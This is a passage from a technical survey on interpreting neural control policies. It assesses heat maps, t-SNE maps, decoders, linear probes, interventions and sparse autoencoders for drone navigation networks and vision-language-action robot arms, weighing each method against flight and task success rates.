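The first kind of picture is a t-SNE map (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding), which arranges hundreds of camera frames on a page so that similar frames lie close together. A convolutional network first converts each frame i into a list of numbers x_i. The program then turns the distances between these lists into probabilities:

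p(j|i) = exp(−‖x_i − x_j‖² / 2σ_i²) / Σ_(k≠i) exp(−‖x_i − x_k‖² / 2σ_i²)

The frames most like frame i get nearly all of the probability, and σ_i sets how fast it falls off with distance. The positions of the frames on the page give a second set of probabilities, q(j|i), in a similar way. (The standard version uses Student's t distribution for this second set, hence the name.) The program then shifts the positions by gradient descent to reduce the mismatch

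C = Σ_i Σ_j p(j|i) · log( p(j|i) / q(j|i) )

A term in this sum is large when two similar frames lie far apart on the page, so the program mainly keeps similar frames together. The distance between separate clusters means much less.

Luo and colleagues tinted each frame red if the policy chose to go forward, green if it chose left and blue if it chose right. A sensible policy should take the same action in similar frames, so its map should have patches of a single colour. The good policy's map mostly had such patches. The chapter's map for the policy that never went left contains 400 frames from eight flights. Most are red, a few scattered ones are blue, and none are green.

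The two publications report different results for the poor policy. In the paper, the three colours are scattered across the map because the actions were about equally likely. In the chapter, every frame is green, and the drone always moved left. The maps may come from different training runs, or perhaps the chapter's drone always took its most likely action while the paper's drone chose at random according to the probabilities. If left has a probability of 34% and the other two actions have 33% each, always taking the most likely action gives an entirely green map, while choosing at random gives a mixture of colours.

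The t-SNE map of the good policy led Luo and colleagues to a fault they had not expected. The map has 625 frames from seven flights. In one blue cluster, the cubes are at the left edge of the image, where the drone should go left, but similar frames elsewhere on the map are green. When the researchers checked the raw data, they found that the drone got stuck in such places, moving left and right repeatedly. The other faults in the experiment were known before anyone plotted the data.

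### Images that trigger an action

Class visualisation generates an image that makes the policy as likely as possible to take a chosen action. The program starts from random noise, calculates how the probability of the action would change with each pixel, and adjusts the pixels to raise it:

s ← s + η · ∂π(a|s)/∂s

Here s is the image, π(a|s) is the probability of action a given that image, and η is the step size. A gradient heat map displays the same derivative, but here the program uses it to change the image. It repeats the step many times while keeping the policy's weights fixed.

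For the good policy, the image for "left" had a dark patch on the left, as if a cube were blocking the view there. The patch was in the middle for "forward" and on the right for "right". The poor policy produced three murky images with no clear differences. For the policy that never went left, only the image for "right" made sense. In the chapter, its image for "left" is an almost empty view, which never occurs in the simulation, and its image for "forward" shows an object on the left.

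Luo and colleagues traced this fault to too high a learning rate, which sets how far each round of training moves the weights. As a result, early successes with moving right and forward nearly eliminated the probability of going left. Their remedy was to lower the rate and retrain. The pictures show the symptom, but not whether the cause was the learning rate or something else, such as a shortage of cubes on the left during training.

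The generated images also depend on a lot of manual adjustment. The basic procedure can give poor results, so the chapter recommends blurring the image between steps, normalising it with the statistics of the training images, or using very large steps. An engineer who already knows that a policy can't turn left may stop adjusting once the image looks roughly as expected.

The third kind of picture was Grad-CAM. For the good policy, the nearest cube was usually the brightest object, though the ground was also bright in one frame. For the poor policy, the bright regions jumped from frame to frame. For the policy that never went left, the cubes were dark and the horizon was bright. The chapter concludes that this policy ignored the cubes and steered by the shape of the horizon.

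That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the policy having collected every cube on the right, and with the class visualisation for "right", which has a dark patch on the right. A cube does interrupt the line of the horizon, so both pictures may be partly right. But Grad-CAM also leaves a region dark when that region counts against the action, and Rosynski and colleagues later found that maps from deep layers are often inverted. Luo and colleagues called the inverted colours odd.

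### Would a count of actions have been enough?

The 400 frames on the t-SNE map include no left turns, which suggests that the policy rarely or never turns left. If it turned left on one step in a hundred, 400 independent steps would contain no left turn only about 2% of the time. Steps within a flight are not independent, but the chapter also reports that the policy collected 100% of the cubes on its right and none on its left, which anyone can count without access to the network.

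A count showing no left turns doesn't prove that a policy is faulty, because a sound policy would also make none on a course with no cubes on the left. The t-SNE map rules out that explanation because it shows the frames themselves. A count would also miss the fault in the good policy, since a drone that shuffles left and right has normal totals for both. Counting immediate reversals would catch this fault, but only if someone thought to do it. On the map, two similar groups of frames appear in different colours, so a viewer can notice the fault without having guessed it beforehand. The most useful picture in the experiment was therefore a way of browsing recorded behaviour, and it used the network's features only to sort the frames.

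When Luo and colleagues inspected the pictures, they knew which policy each one came from. They did not give unlabelled pictures to other engineers or measure how often a picture of a sound policy looks faulty.

### Heat maps of working policies

Most later drone studies drew heat maps of a policy that already flew reasonably well. In *Deep Drone Racing*, Kaufmann, Loquercio and colleagues (2018) trained a network to guide a racing drone through gates. The network takes a colour image and outputs a flight direction and speed, which a conventional planner and controller carry out. The training images came from tracks with the gates in slightly different places. In simulation at up to 8 m/s, the drone coped with gates that swung by up to 1.5 times their own size, while a drone following a precomputed path failed with even tiny movements. On a real track, the drone still got through when the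 experimenters moved the gates by hand during the flight.

Kaufmann and colleagues' Grad-CAM maps are red and yellow on the gates and mostly blue on the background. They say this explains why the drone can handle moving gates. The flights are better evidence than the maps that the policy steers by the gates. Moving a gate while the rest of the scene stays in place tests this directly, because a policy that steered by the background would have flown to where the gate used to be. The maps are consistent with this result, but they cover only a few frames. There is also no map from a network trained with fixed gates, and such a map might have highlighted the gates just as strongly.

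Kaufmann and colleagues also describe a failure that a heat map would probably not reveal. In a test with a narrow gate, the drone coped with obstructions covering up to half of the gate, but its success rate dropped quickly beyond that. This is partly because the network can't distinguish the top edge from the bottom when only one is visible, so the drone overcorrects. A heat map could well highlight the visible edge, which is the right place to look, even though the command is wrong. They also warn that performance will degrade if the surroundings look very different from those in training. A heat map that highlights gates in familiar surroundings doesn't test for this.

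Schilling, Lecoeur and colleagues (2019) obtained a less tidy heat map in *Learning Vision-based Flight in Drone Swarms by Imitation*. They trained drones to fly as a flock by sight alone. Each drone joins the images from six cameras into a strip of 128 × 768 pixels, which its network uses to compute a velocity. The network learned to imitate a flocking rule that uses the positions of all the drones to keep them close together without collisions. Nine drones flew this way in simulation. In a hall, one real drone followed another around a circle for six minutes at a steady distance.

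The brightest region of Schilling and colleagues' Grad-CAM map was near the other drone but not exactly on it. They attributed this to the coarseness of the last convolutional layer, whose feature maps have only 8 × 48 cells. Eight cells span each simulated camera's 135-degree view, so each cell covers about 17 degrees, which is more than a metre at a distance of 4 metres. The network also gave some weight to cluttered parts of the hall, such as the control room behind the drone.

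The weight on the control room deserved a follow-up. The room doesn't move, so its place in the image indicates which way the drone is facing and roughly where it is in the hall. A policy trained in that hall could use the room as a spurious cue. The weight could also be harmless, if the network is merely responding to clutter that looks a little like a drone. Covering the control room or replacing it in the images would have settled which explanation was right. Schilling and colleagues had the means to do this, because they had made training images by pasting simulated drones onto photographs of the hall, but they report no such test. The spurious cue therefore remains a reasonable suspicion, though most heat maps in this field have produced less than that.

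He and colleagues inspected a less reliable policy, which reached its goal without hitting a rock in about 75% of simulated flights. In one flight, with a rock ahead, the drone slowed down, climbed and turned right, and the SHAP-CAM map marked the rock's edge. One individual feature map responded to both edges of the rock and contributed most to slowing down. Another covered the rock and some of the ground and contributed to the climb. A third responded to the right-hand edge with free space beside it and contributed to the right turn.

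This is a believable account of how the drone got round the rock, but He and colleagues acknowledge that some of their explanations don't make sense, which they attribute to imperfect training. They collected attributions from 2,858 steps across 20 flights. At the policy's usual success rate, about five of those flights would have failed. They report no comparison of the heat maps from failed and successful flights, which could have shown whether the senseless explanations tended to come before a crash.

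He and colleagues then retrained the network in another simulator, with trees for obstacles and a fixed flying height, and tested it on a real drone. The drone flew around a large tree to a goal behind it, but its commands, which had been smooth in simulation, oscillated. The researchers suspect that the drone's dynamics and camera images differed from those in simulation. The heat maps had not revealed the problem, and hardly could have, because they were made for the network before it was retrained. Each heat map also describes a single frame, and an oscillation is a pattern over many frames.

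Another weakness is that a heat map may reflect a quirk of one training run. Rajbhandari, Veda and colleagues (2025) addressed this in *Understanding visual attention beehind bee-inspired UAV navigation* by independently training four policies to fly a simulated drone through tunnels with pillars. The policies saw only optic flow, the apparent motion of the surroundings across the view, which is faster for nearby objects. The program computed it from the drone's true velocity and distances. The researchers then calculated Shapley values for all four policies on the same recorded flights.

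In all four, the highest scores were at the edges of the nearest obstacle, where the optic flow changes abruptly. Areas with fast flow, such as the middle of the obstacle and the closest parts of the walls, also scored high. Rajbhandari and colleagues conclude that the pattern comes from the task and the type of input rather than from one particular network. They also suggest that real bees respond strongly to such edges, but four simulated drones are weak evidence for that.

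Part of the pattern may come from how Shapley values work. If a policy is a fixed weighted sum of its inputs, c = Σ w_i x_i, the Shapley value of input i is w_i(x_i − x′_i), where x′ is the baseline. A region with unusually fast flow then gets a high score even if the policy weights all regions equally. This could explain why the obstacle centres were bright, but not why the edges were brighter still. Blurring the edges and flying the tunnels again would test the idea directly. Rajbhandari and colleagues did not try this, and they give no success rate for the flights.

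### Liquid networks in changed scenery

Chahine, Hasani and colleagues (2023), in *Robust flight navigation out of distribution with liquid neural networks*, put heat maps beside far more flight data than any of these studies. They compared six kinds of network on a real drone. Two were liquid networks, in which each neuron's state x changes according to

dx/dt = −[1/τ + f(x, I)] · x + f(x, I) · A

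where I is the input, τ is a fixed time constant, A is a learned constant and f is a learned function. If f held still, the state would approach its resting value with a time constant of 1/(1/τ + f). With τ at 1 second, that is half a second when f is 1 per second and a tenth of a second when f is 9. Since f depends on the input, the neuron reacts faster to some scenes than to others. The version called NCP solves this equation numerically, and the version called CfC uses a faster approximate formula.

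The drone had to fly to a target, a red camping chair in the tests, from about 10 metres away. All six networks learned to imitate a human pilot's flights in a wood. Each had convolutional layers of the same design, which reduced the image to 128 numbers, followed by its own kind of memory. Two were liquid networks, and the others were an LSTM (a widely used recurrent network), two more networks that work in continuous time (GRU-ODE and ODE-RNN) and one that applies convolutions over time (TCN). A flight succeeded if the drone got within 2 metres and kept the chair in the middle of the image for 10 seconds.

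Chahine and colleagues flew each network 40 times at each of four sites: the part of the woods used for training, another part of the same woods, a campus lawn with buildings and reflective metal structures in view, and a brick patio with other chairs, some of them red.

| Network | Training wood | Other wood | Lawn | Patio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CfC (liquid) | 85% | 95% | 90% | 67.5% |
| NCP (liquid) | 100% | 95% | 57.5% | 52.5% |
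| LSTM | 82.5% | 92.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| ODE-RNN | 62.5% | 82.5% | 17.5% | 25% |
| GRU-ODE | 50% | 17.5% | 32.5% | 17.5% |
| TCN | 7.5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The LSTM and the CfC network performed similarly in the two woods, but on the patio the LSTM succeeded 11 times and CfC 27 times. The difference was even clearer at longer distances. From 20 metres away in the training wood, twice the distance used in training, CfC succeeded in nine flights out of ten, NCP in five, ODE-RNN in one and the LSTM in none. From 30 metres, only the liquid networks ever reached the target, CfC twice and NCP once.

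Liquid networks did not always perform best. On the lawn, NCP did slightly worse than the LSTM. When the experimenters hung a black curtain over half of the chair there, CfC's success rate fell by about 30% and the LSTM's by about 60%, while NCP and ODE-RNN did about as well as before.

To explain these results, Chahine and colleagues drew VisualBackProp maps of the convolutional layers. In their examples, the maps of both liquid networks marked the chair from the start of the flight much more clearly than the other networks' maps did. The researchers take this as evidence that liquid networks learn what matters for the task and ignore the rest of the scene.

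### Did the heat maps predict the flights?

The heat maps published with the flight results did not always match them. Chahine and colleagues describe two flights in which the LSTM lost its target even though its heat map had marked the chair, so approving the policy on the basis of that map would have been a mistake. They suggest that something in the surroundings distracted the network, or that its memory made poor use of what the convolutional layers had found. VisualBackProp can't distinguish between these explanations because it covers only the convolutional layers.

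In another example, Chahine and colleagues varied the brightness, contrast and colour of the training images, and zoomed into photographs to simulate approaches to the target. The heat maps of all the networks improved greatly and became centred on the target, but the researchers reported that this did not make the networks fly reliably in new surroundings.

Both liquid networks, CfC and NCP, had good heat maps, but on the lawn CfC succeeded in 36 of 40 flights and NCP in only 23, a difference too large to attribute to chance. The LSTM had worse maps and succeeded in 25. Anyone who ranked the three networks by their maps would have expected NCP to do much better than the LSTM on the lawn.

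Testing whether heat maps predict success rates would require a score for each map, calculated before the flights, such as the share of its brightness that falls on the chair. Six networks and four sites would give 24 pairs of map scores and success rates to compare. Chahine and colleagues show only example frames, without such scores, so their data can't settle whether heat maps have some predictive value on average. They also ran a numerical test, changing the brightness, contrast, colour and noise of recorded frames and measuring how far the commands drifted. This did not predict success particularly well either. The LSTM was among the most stable networks after the liquid ones, but it did badly on the patio.

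The heat maps did have one practical use. In a longer task, the drone had to fly to three chairs in turn, and a program measured the largest bright patch in the heat map. When the patch was big enough, the program treated the chair as reached and made the drone climb 1.6 metres, which took the chair out of view. The network then resumed control and flew the drone towards the next chair. CfC completed 14 of 20 such flights. The heat map served as a chair detector, which requires only that the bright patch grow as the chair gets closer. Using the map this way also complicates the comparison with the other networks, since a network with a poor heat map could fail the task because the program failed to detect that the drone had arrived.

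Quach, Chahine and colleagues (2024) followed up with *Gaussian Splatting to Real World Flight Navigation Transfer with Liquid Networks*, which reports flight results but no heat maps. They trained liquid networks (CfCs) and an LSTM entirely in simulation, in a room reconstructed from 430 phone photographs using Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as millions of small coloured blobs. The drone had to fly up to a coloured target, then turn left if it was red and right if it was blue. In the rendered room, the best liquid network handled 96% of first targets and the LSTM handled 72%. In the real room, in 40 flights each, the liquid network handled 75% and the LSTM 12.5%. On an outdoor lawn, the liquid network handled 50% and the LSTM none.

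This result doesn't rely on any picture, and it supports the earlier finding that liquid networks cope better with changed scenery. The most common failure was losing sight of the target during the approach, but sometimes the drone flew up to the target correctly and then turned the wrong way. A heat map would be of little use against wrong turns, because the policy has to look at the target to see its colour. The target should therefore be bright whether the network gets the colour right or wrong.

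Quach and colleagues also trained the same liquid design five times and tested each network on a simulated course of 100 targets. Two of the networks reached about 94 targets on average, and the other three reached between 4 and 7. Because training runs can differ this much, a heat map of one network is weak evidence about its architecture. Chahine and colleagues selected the best configuration of each type for their flights, so some of the differences in their table and heat maps may come from random variation between training runs.

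### Drone studies from 2026

Recent drone papers use newer networks but offer much the same kind of evidence as earlier ones. *CMRL* compares Grad-CAM maps of its own policy with those of MAVRL, a competing policy that also flies from depth images. The paper's own policy responds more strongly to small and distant obstacles, while MAVRL's maps are weaker or more diffuse. The paper describes these patterns as qualitative and consistent with its policy's better navigation.

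Comparing two policies is better than showing one alone, but the paper interprets its own policy's map generously. It treats the spread of the other policy's map over obstacles and background as a lack of focus, yet suggests that when its own policy's map spreads to the area around an obstacle, which is also background, the policy is more sensitive to safety margins. Someone who didn't know which policy flew better might have drawn the opposite conclusion from the maps.

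*Omni-IGN* (2026) uses a signal that is easier to check. Its drone uses four camera views to look for the place shown in a photograph. The network multiplies the features from each view by a weight before combining them, and the weights add up to 100%, so 25% each means no preference. The paper plots the weights for three real flights. In one, the left-hand view contains the traffic cone and cabinets from the photograph. The paper presents its examples as showing that the weights follow the target scene as the drone turns.

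As with other attention weights, a high weight on a view does not guarantee that later layers use that view. Three flights are enough to show that the largest weight can be on the correct side. Because there are only four weights at each moment, a program could count how often this happens by comparing them with the true direction of the goal over hundreds of flights.

*ProtoVis-Nav* (2026) comes closest to a measurement. It overlays attention maps on a drone's camera images and uses the true target position to draw a box around the region the drone should move to next. In its two examples, one in cruising flight and one during landing, the attention peaks in or near the box. The paper also averages attention over 1,000 frames, but only between groups of internal elements. These averages show that the element for the next waypoint draws mainly on the network's movement-related visual elements,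 but they do not show where in the image those elements point. Counting how often the peak fell inside the box over those 1,000 frames would have given a hit rate that could be compared between good and bad flights.

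## Reading what the policy represents inside

Heat maps don't show what a policy holds in memory. Memory was one possible reason that Chahine and colleagues' LSTM lost a chair its heat map had highlighted. Engineers can study internal values more directly by training another network, called a decoder, to translate them into readable quantities such as metres or degrees. A probe is a smaller tool for the same purpose, and it reads one piece of information from a trained policy with fixed weights.

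### Decoding a racing drone's state

*SkyDreamer*, the racing policy that goes from pixels to motor commands, has a built-in decoder. Verraest and colleagues designed the policy around a world model, a network that learns to predict what will happen to the drone from past observations and commands. A separate network first simplifies each camera image to a 64 × 64 mask of the pixels that belong to a gate. The world model also receives the drone's rotation rates, its propeller speeds and the layout of the next few gates.

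Ninety times a second, the world model updates an internal state with two parts, a memory h and a code z for the latest observation o. Leaving out some random sampling, one step is

h_t = f(h_(t−1), z_(t−1), u_(t−1))

z_t = e(h_t, o_t)

u_t = π(h_t, z_t)

s_t = d(h_t, z_t)

where u_t holds the four motor commands and s_t holds the decoded values. The functions f, e, π and d are separate networks.

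The decoder d is trained to reproduce privileged information from h and z. This information is available in a simulator but not on a real drone, and includes the drone's exact position, velocity and orientation, the angles at which its camera is mounted, and physical constants such as drag. Training also uses the decoder's errors to adjust f and e, which pushes the internal state to contain this information. An engineer can compare a decoded position with a measured one, but has to judge by eye the camera image that Romero and colleagues' racing policy reconstructs instead.

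The decoder still works in real flight, because it needs only h and z. Verraest and colleagues measured its accuracy on 20 simulated drones with different motors, aerodynamics and camera angles, each of which completed a flight of 2,000 steps (22 seconds). Position errors typically had a standard deviation of 10 to 15 cm, and velocity errors about 0.5 m/s along each axis. These errors are small for a drone that covers 14 cm between commands at its top speed of 13 m/s. But all 20 flights succeeded, so the test didn't measure the decoder's accuracy just before a crash.

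For the camera angles, the standard deviation of the error was about 1°. Each angle varied over a range of 10° in training, so a decoder that always output the middle of the range would have had a standard deviation of 2.9°. For drag, the decoder did no better than such a constant guess, and it also failed to recover how strongly each motor turns the drone about its vertical axis. It did best on quantities with a strong, direct effect on the sensor readings, such as the top speed of the motors. A display of decoded values would still show a figure for drag, and that figure would look as trustworthy as the one for position.

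In one real flight, the battery ran down and the top motor speed fell from 3,200 to 2,200 rad/s, below the training minimum of 2,480. The decoded value fell with it, and the drone adjusted its path and finished its five laps.

Decoded values also help with debugging. The internal state depends only on past observations and commands, which a flight log records. If the decoded path of a real flight drifts away from the true one, an engineer can retrain the world model and run it on the old log to check whether the drift has gone, without flying again. Verraest and colleagues say this greatly speeds up work on vision problems, though they don't count the faults they found this way. Like any test on recordings, a replay can show that the estimate has improved, but not that the drone flies better.

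### Good flights with poor estimates

The quality of the decoded parameters varied between training runs. In some runs the estimates were less accurate and drifted considerably during flight, but Verraest and colleagues saw no significant loss of flight performance.

One possible explanation is that the policy doesn't need those parameters. If one motor is weak, the drone starts to roll, the gyroscope measures the rotation, and the policy can correct it without estimating the motor's strength. Another is that the internal state contains what the policy needs, but in a form that this decoder reads badly. In either case, a wrong decoded value doesn't necessarily mean that the drone is about to fail.

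A correct decoded value is also weak evidence that the policy uses it. In the equations above, π and d both read the same internal state, and the motor commands don't depend on the decoder's output. Training the decoder makes the state contain the drone's position, but it doesn't make π use that position to steer. The flight with the failing battery doesn't settle whether π does. The estimate and the flight path changed together, but the policy also receives the measured propeller speeds and could have adjusted to those.

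The one exception is the decoded position relative to the next gate, because an error in the displayed value also affects control of the drone. An ordinary program uses this position to detect when the drone has passed through the gate, then gives the policy the layout of the gates that follow. The program originally did this once the decoded distance past the gate exceeded zero. On one real flight, a small decoding error kept the distance from exceeding zero, and the team had to abort. They then moved the threshold to 15 cm before the gate.

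### Decoding a map of the surroundings

In *MAD*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a world model that decodes into a map. Their system, Mapping-Aware Dreamer, flies a drone between obstacles using depth images of 18 × 32 pixels. The map covers a box around the drone, 8 metres long, 8 metres wide and 4 metres high, divided into 4,000 cubes with 40 cm edges. An occupancy map marks the cubes that contain an obstacle, and a visibility map marks those the camera has observed so far in the flight. Together, the two maps distinguish free space from unknown space, including in areas that have left the camera's view.

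The training penalty for the two maps is

L = BCE(ô ∧ v, o ∧ v) + BCE(v̂, v)

where o and v are the true occupancy and visibility, ô and v̂ are the decoded versions, and BCE (binary cross-entropy) grows as a decoded probability moves away from the true 0 or 1. The symbol ∧ removes every cube that the camera has never observed. Training therefore never corrects the occupancy decoded for an unseen cube, and an engineer should disregard it.

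The map can also leave out things the policy responds to. During training, the simulator marks a cube as occupied if the cube's centre lies inside an obstacle. A pole thinner than 40 cm can fit between the centres, so even the correct map may not contain it. The pole may still appear in the depth image and affect the command.

In some experiments, the researchers trained decoders whose errors adjusted only the decoder, not the rest of the model. Such a decoder can recover only information that the internal state already contains, so it works as a kind of probe. One produced informative depth images from a model that had never learned to reconstruct them. Others estimated the drone's velocity from a model whose only input was the depth image. These estimates were better when the model had learned from the two maps than when it had learned to reconstruct depth images. Keeping a map up to date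 requires knowing how the drone has moved, so better velocity estimates are a reasonable by-product of learning from maps.

Policies that used this internal state succeeded more often than policies trained directly on depth images. The advantage remained when the researchers froze the world model and trained a new policy on it for a different task, racing through gates. These results indicate that the state as a whole is useful, but not that the policy uses the part the decoder draws as a map. As Zhang, Wang and colleagues point out, nothing checks the commands against the map. The drone could fly into a cube that its map marks as occupied. In a conventional pipeline, by contrast, the planner works from the map.

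### Probes

Much of the recent research on internal values, and all the experiments from here on, concern robot arms run by vision-language-action models. These start from a model already trained on images and text, then learn to turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. In some, a separate part, the action expert, produces the movements using information from the image-and-text part (the backbone).

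Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, used linear probes, the simplest kind. They averaged the values of one layer into a list x and predicted a quantity ξ, such as the height of the gripper, by

ξ̂ = w · x + b

The policy stays frozen, and only the weights w and the constant b are fitted, using examples where the true value is known. The usual score is R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a probe that does no better than always predicting the average. In four models, the probes recovered both the robot's state and its upcoming actions, and were generally more accurate on the state.

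Probes applied to each layer show where information becomes readable. In *A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), the gripper's position was readable from the first layer, but the target object's position appeared only between layers 12 and 21 of the backbone and from layer 18 of the action expert.

A high score can be misleading, because a probe will use anything correlated with the quantity it is meant to read. *SWEEP-Bench* (2026) tests whether policies take account of the speed of objects on a conveyor belt. After one second, a fast object is further along the belt than a slow one, so a probe could score well on speed by reading position. To prevent this, the researchers used frames in which the object was at the same eight positions whatever its speed. They also held the arm still, since its movements would have revealed the speed.

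The early layers of a network still contain most of the image, so a powerful enough probe could learn to find the target by itself. Its success would then be weak evidence that the policy represents the target. This is a good reason to prefer a linear probe, which can only add up values already in the layer.

### Information that does not guide the action

Grant, Zhao and Wang (March 2026) reported in *Not All Features Are Created Equal* that linear probes could identify, with over 99% accuracy, the kind of instruction a policy had received. But the instruction had little effect on what the policies did when the scene alone suggested a task. π0.5, one of the most studied of these models, did a task in 29 of 30 trials when the experimenters told it not to.

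Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, tested this by keeping each simulated scene as it was in training and changing the instruction to name a different object within reach. Probes could identify the newly requested object from the policies' internal values with high accuracy. But across four policies, the arm went for the original object in 86.5 to 98.3% of trials and for the requested one in 0.5 to 13.0%. Two of the policies did much the same on real robots.

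It is not surprising that these probes succeed, because the input names the object and a probe would fail only if the network lost that information. The policies also responded to language. On one set of tasks, replacing the whole instruction with a random sentence cut the success rate of π0.5 from 98.0% to 11.7%. The instruction affected the movements but did not determine which object the arm picked up.

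An object's position is a better test because instructions don't state it, so the network has to infer it from the image. In 300 simulated episodes with objects moved from their usual places, *ProbeAct* (2026) compares the position that a probe read from the policy's internal values with the place where the gripper first closed.

| Episodes | Probe's distance from the object | Gripper's distance from the object |
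|---|---|---|
| Successful | 3.4 cm | 7.8 cm |
| Failed | 10.4 cm | 34.9 cm |

(For the probe's error in failed episodes, the paper's text gives 12.4 cm, but its table gives 10.4 cm.) The paper concludes that the policy's internal features still contained the information needed for a correct grasp, and that the policy failed to turn them into the right motor commands. This explains most of the 35 cm, but the probe's own error also tripled in the failed episodes, so the policy's perception had probably got worse too. A gripper that closed exactly where the probe pointed would have been 10 cm off, enough to miss many objects.

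*SWEEP-Bench* found a similar gap on the conveyor belt. At the high speeds where three of its policies began to fail, probes could still distinguish neighbouring speeds. In *ReRead* (2026), a small added network corrects the movements of a frozen policy. With access to the policy's internal values, it reached a success rate of 81.45%, compared with 75.82% for an otherwise identical network without that access. Giving the corrector an additional image encoder didn't improve on this, so the policy apparently held useful information that its output layers did not use.

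A network can contain information without using it. A decoder or probe can test whether the information is there, but testing whether the policy uses it requires changing that information inside the network and checking whether the policy's output changes.

### Testing for use by changing internal values

The experimenter leaves the camera image alone, changes the information inside the network and checks whether the command changes accordingly. A linear probe shows which change to make. To move its reading from ξ̂ to a chosen value ξ*, Buurmeijer and colleagues add to the internal values

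u = (ξ* − ξ̂) · w / ‖w‖²

This is the smallest change that has the desired effect on the reading. (Multiplying u by w gives exactly ξ* − ξ̂.)

Suppose a layer has only two values, x₁ and x₂, and a probe reads the distance to a gate as 3x₁ + 4x₂. To raise the reading by 5 metres, the formula adds 5 × (3, 4) / 25, which is 0.6 to x₁ and 0.8 to x₂. If the rest of the policy computes its command as x₁, the command rises by 0.6. If it computes 4x₁ − 3x₂, the command changes by 2.4 − 2.4 = 0. The probe is equally accurate for both policies, and only the intervention shows that the second does not use the distance.

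Buurmeijer and colleagues treat whether a feature can be read and whether it can be controlled as independent properties. They edited features continuously in π0.5, in simulation and on a real robot arm. The edits kept the chosen features within set limits more often and added about 1% to the computation, and the robot still did its tasks.

An intervention needs controls, because a large enough disturbance anywhere will upset a network. *Spatially Grounded Latent Lookahead for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) gives a well-controlled example. Its policy completed 2,255 of 2,402 simulated episodes when left unaltered, and 2,167 when the experimenters replaced one internal signal with random values of the same overall size. Part of that 3.7-percentage-point drop could come from feeding the network values unlike any it had met in training. So they also inserted the signal from a different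 episode, which is realistic but describes the wrong situation, and the policy completed 2,218 episodes. The policy does use the signal's content, but having the right content raises its completion rate by only about 1.5 points.

A fall in the success rate shows that the policy depends on a signal, but not that it uses the signal correctly. Strengthening the signal can show more. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026), a policy succeeded in only 16.6% of trials after the experimenters moved the objects. Amplifying the policy's internal signal for the target, without retraining, raised the rate to 40.8%. The policy already had the skills and some of the information it needed for those extra successes. The other 59% of trials still failed, and the paper allows that a policy may sometimes not locate the moved object.

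Grant and colleagues recorded the internal values of π0.5 during one task, then wrote them over the values in its action expert while the robot faced a different scene with a different instruction. The arm followed the path of the recorded task in 99.6% of 1,968 simulated episodes. On a real arm, it carried out the recorded task in 26 of 26 trials for one pair of tasks and in 18 of 26 with the pair reversed. Random values of the same size produced the recorded task in 1 of 48 trials. When they moved the object by 10 to 15 cm, the arm went to the object's old position in all 50 trials.

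Grant and colleagues conclude that the policy stores movements as paths to fixed coordinates rather than as a notion of the task. The experiment is weaker evidence for this than its percentages make it seem. The researchers overwrote the values in the last two of the action expert's 18 layers, at every position that produces a movement. In the trials on the real arm, they also reused the random numbers from the recorded run. This comes close to replaying the recorded commands, and a replay would go to the old position whatever the policy had learned. Without the intervention, the policy went to the moved object. The results also vary by model and measure. For GR00T N1.5, the rate was 57.0% when the researchers compared commands and 6.7% when they compared the gripper's velocity.

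A smaller edit in the same study is more informative. The experimenters gave the policies no instruction and changed the backbone's values only at the positions where the instruction would have been. In four of five models, this made the robot choose the right task, while random edits and edits taken from the wrong task did not. The information had to pass through the rest of the network to have this effect, so the result can't have been a replay.

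An engineer could run the same kind of test on a drone. For the Delft racer, this would mean altering h and z until the decoded position moved half a metre to the right, while keeping the camera image unchanged. A policy that steers by its position should then correct to the left. The decoded positions in *SkyDreamer* show that the network contains position information, but the paper reports no such experiment, so how much the policy relies on that information is unknown.

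### Finding features without choosing them first

Probes detect only the features that researchers choose to look for. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models* (Häon, Stocking and colleagues, 2025) identifies features without choosing them in advance. In certain layers of a transformer, each neuron adds a fixed list of numbers to the layer's output, scaled by how active the neuron is. The researchers compared these lists with the model's vocabulary and found many neurons whose lists matched groups of related words, even though the finished model outputs only movements.

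They stress that such a match doesn't prove that a neuron affects the robot, so they tested this in simulation. They forced 10 or 20 neurons associated with "fast" to a high value, then did the same with neurons associated with "slow". The arm moved 27.73% further on average with the "fast" neurons than with the "slow" ones.

Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret one at a time. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate the mixture. It converts the values h of one layer into a longer list z, in which only a few entries may differ from zero, and then rebuilds h from that list:

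z = TopK(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

TopK keeps the largest entries and sets the others to zero. Training adjusts both sets of weights to make ĥ as close to h as possible. Researchers hope this forces the network to give each entry of z, called a feature, a single recognisable meaning. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) turned the 4,096 values of a layer in OpenVLA, another of these robot models, into 32,768 features, with about 64 active at a time.

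Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, found features for basic movements, meanings and memorised training episodes. Changing the features changed the robot's behaviour. Training on a small set of demonstrations increased memorisation, while larger sets led to more general features. An engineer might treat features for particular episodes as a warning that a policy has memorised a few recordings.

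A sparse autoencoder can reproduce a layer's values almost perfectly and still lose something the policy needs. In layer 16 of OpenVLA, the reconstruction captured 99.9% of the variation in those values, but when Jin and colleagues ran the policy on the reconstruction, its success rate fell from 68.0% to zero. OpenVLA chooses each component of a movement from 256 discrete levels, so a small error can make it choose the wrong one, and the errors build up in closed loop. π0.5 outputs continuous movements and kept a success rate of at least 95% in the same test.

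To avoid this damage, Jin and colleagues kept the original values and added only the effect of changing a feature. If d_i is the list of numbers that feature i contributes to the reconstruction, then scaling the feature by a factor α gives

h′ = h + (α − 1) · z_i · d_i

Setting α to 0 switches the feature off, setting it to 1 changes nothing, and setting it above 1 amplifies the feature. The researchers looked for features whose activity changed at key moments of a task, such as a grasp or a release. They switched these off one at a time and compared the results with those from switching off randomly chosen features.

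| Where the feature was | Normal success | Event-related feature off | Random feature off |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, last layer | 68.0% | 48.8% | 68.7% |
| π0.5, backbone (four layers) | about 97% | 94.2–96.0% | 95.8–96.3% |
| π0.5, action expert (four layers) | 96.4% | 0.0–15.2% | 73.0–95.7% |

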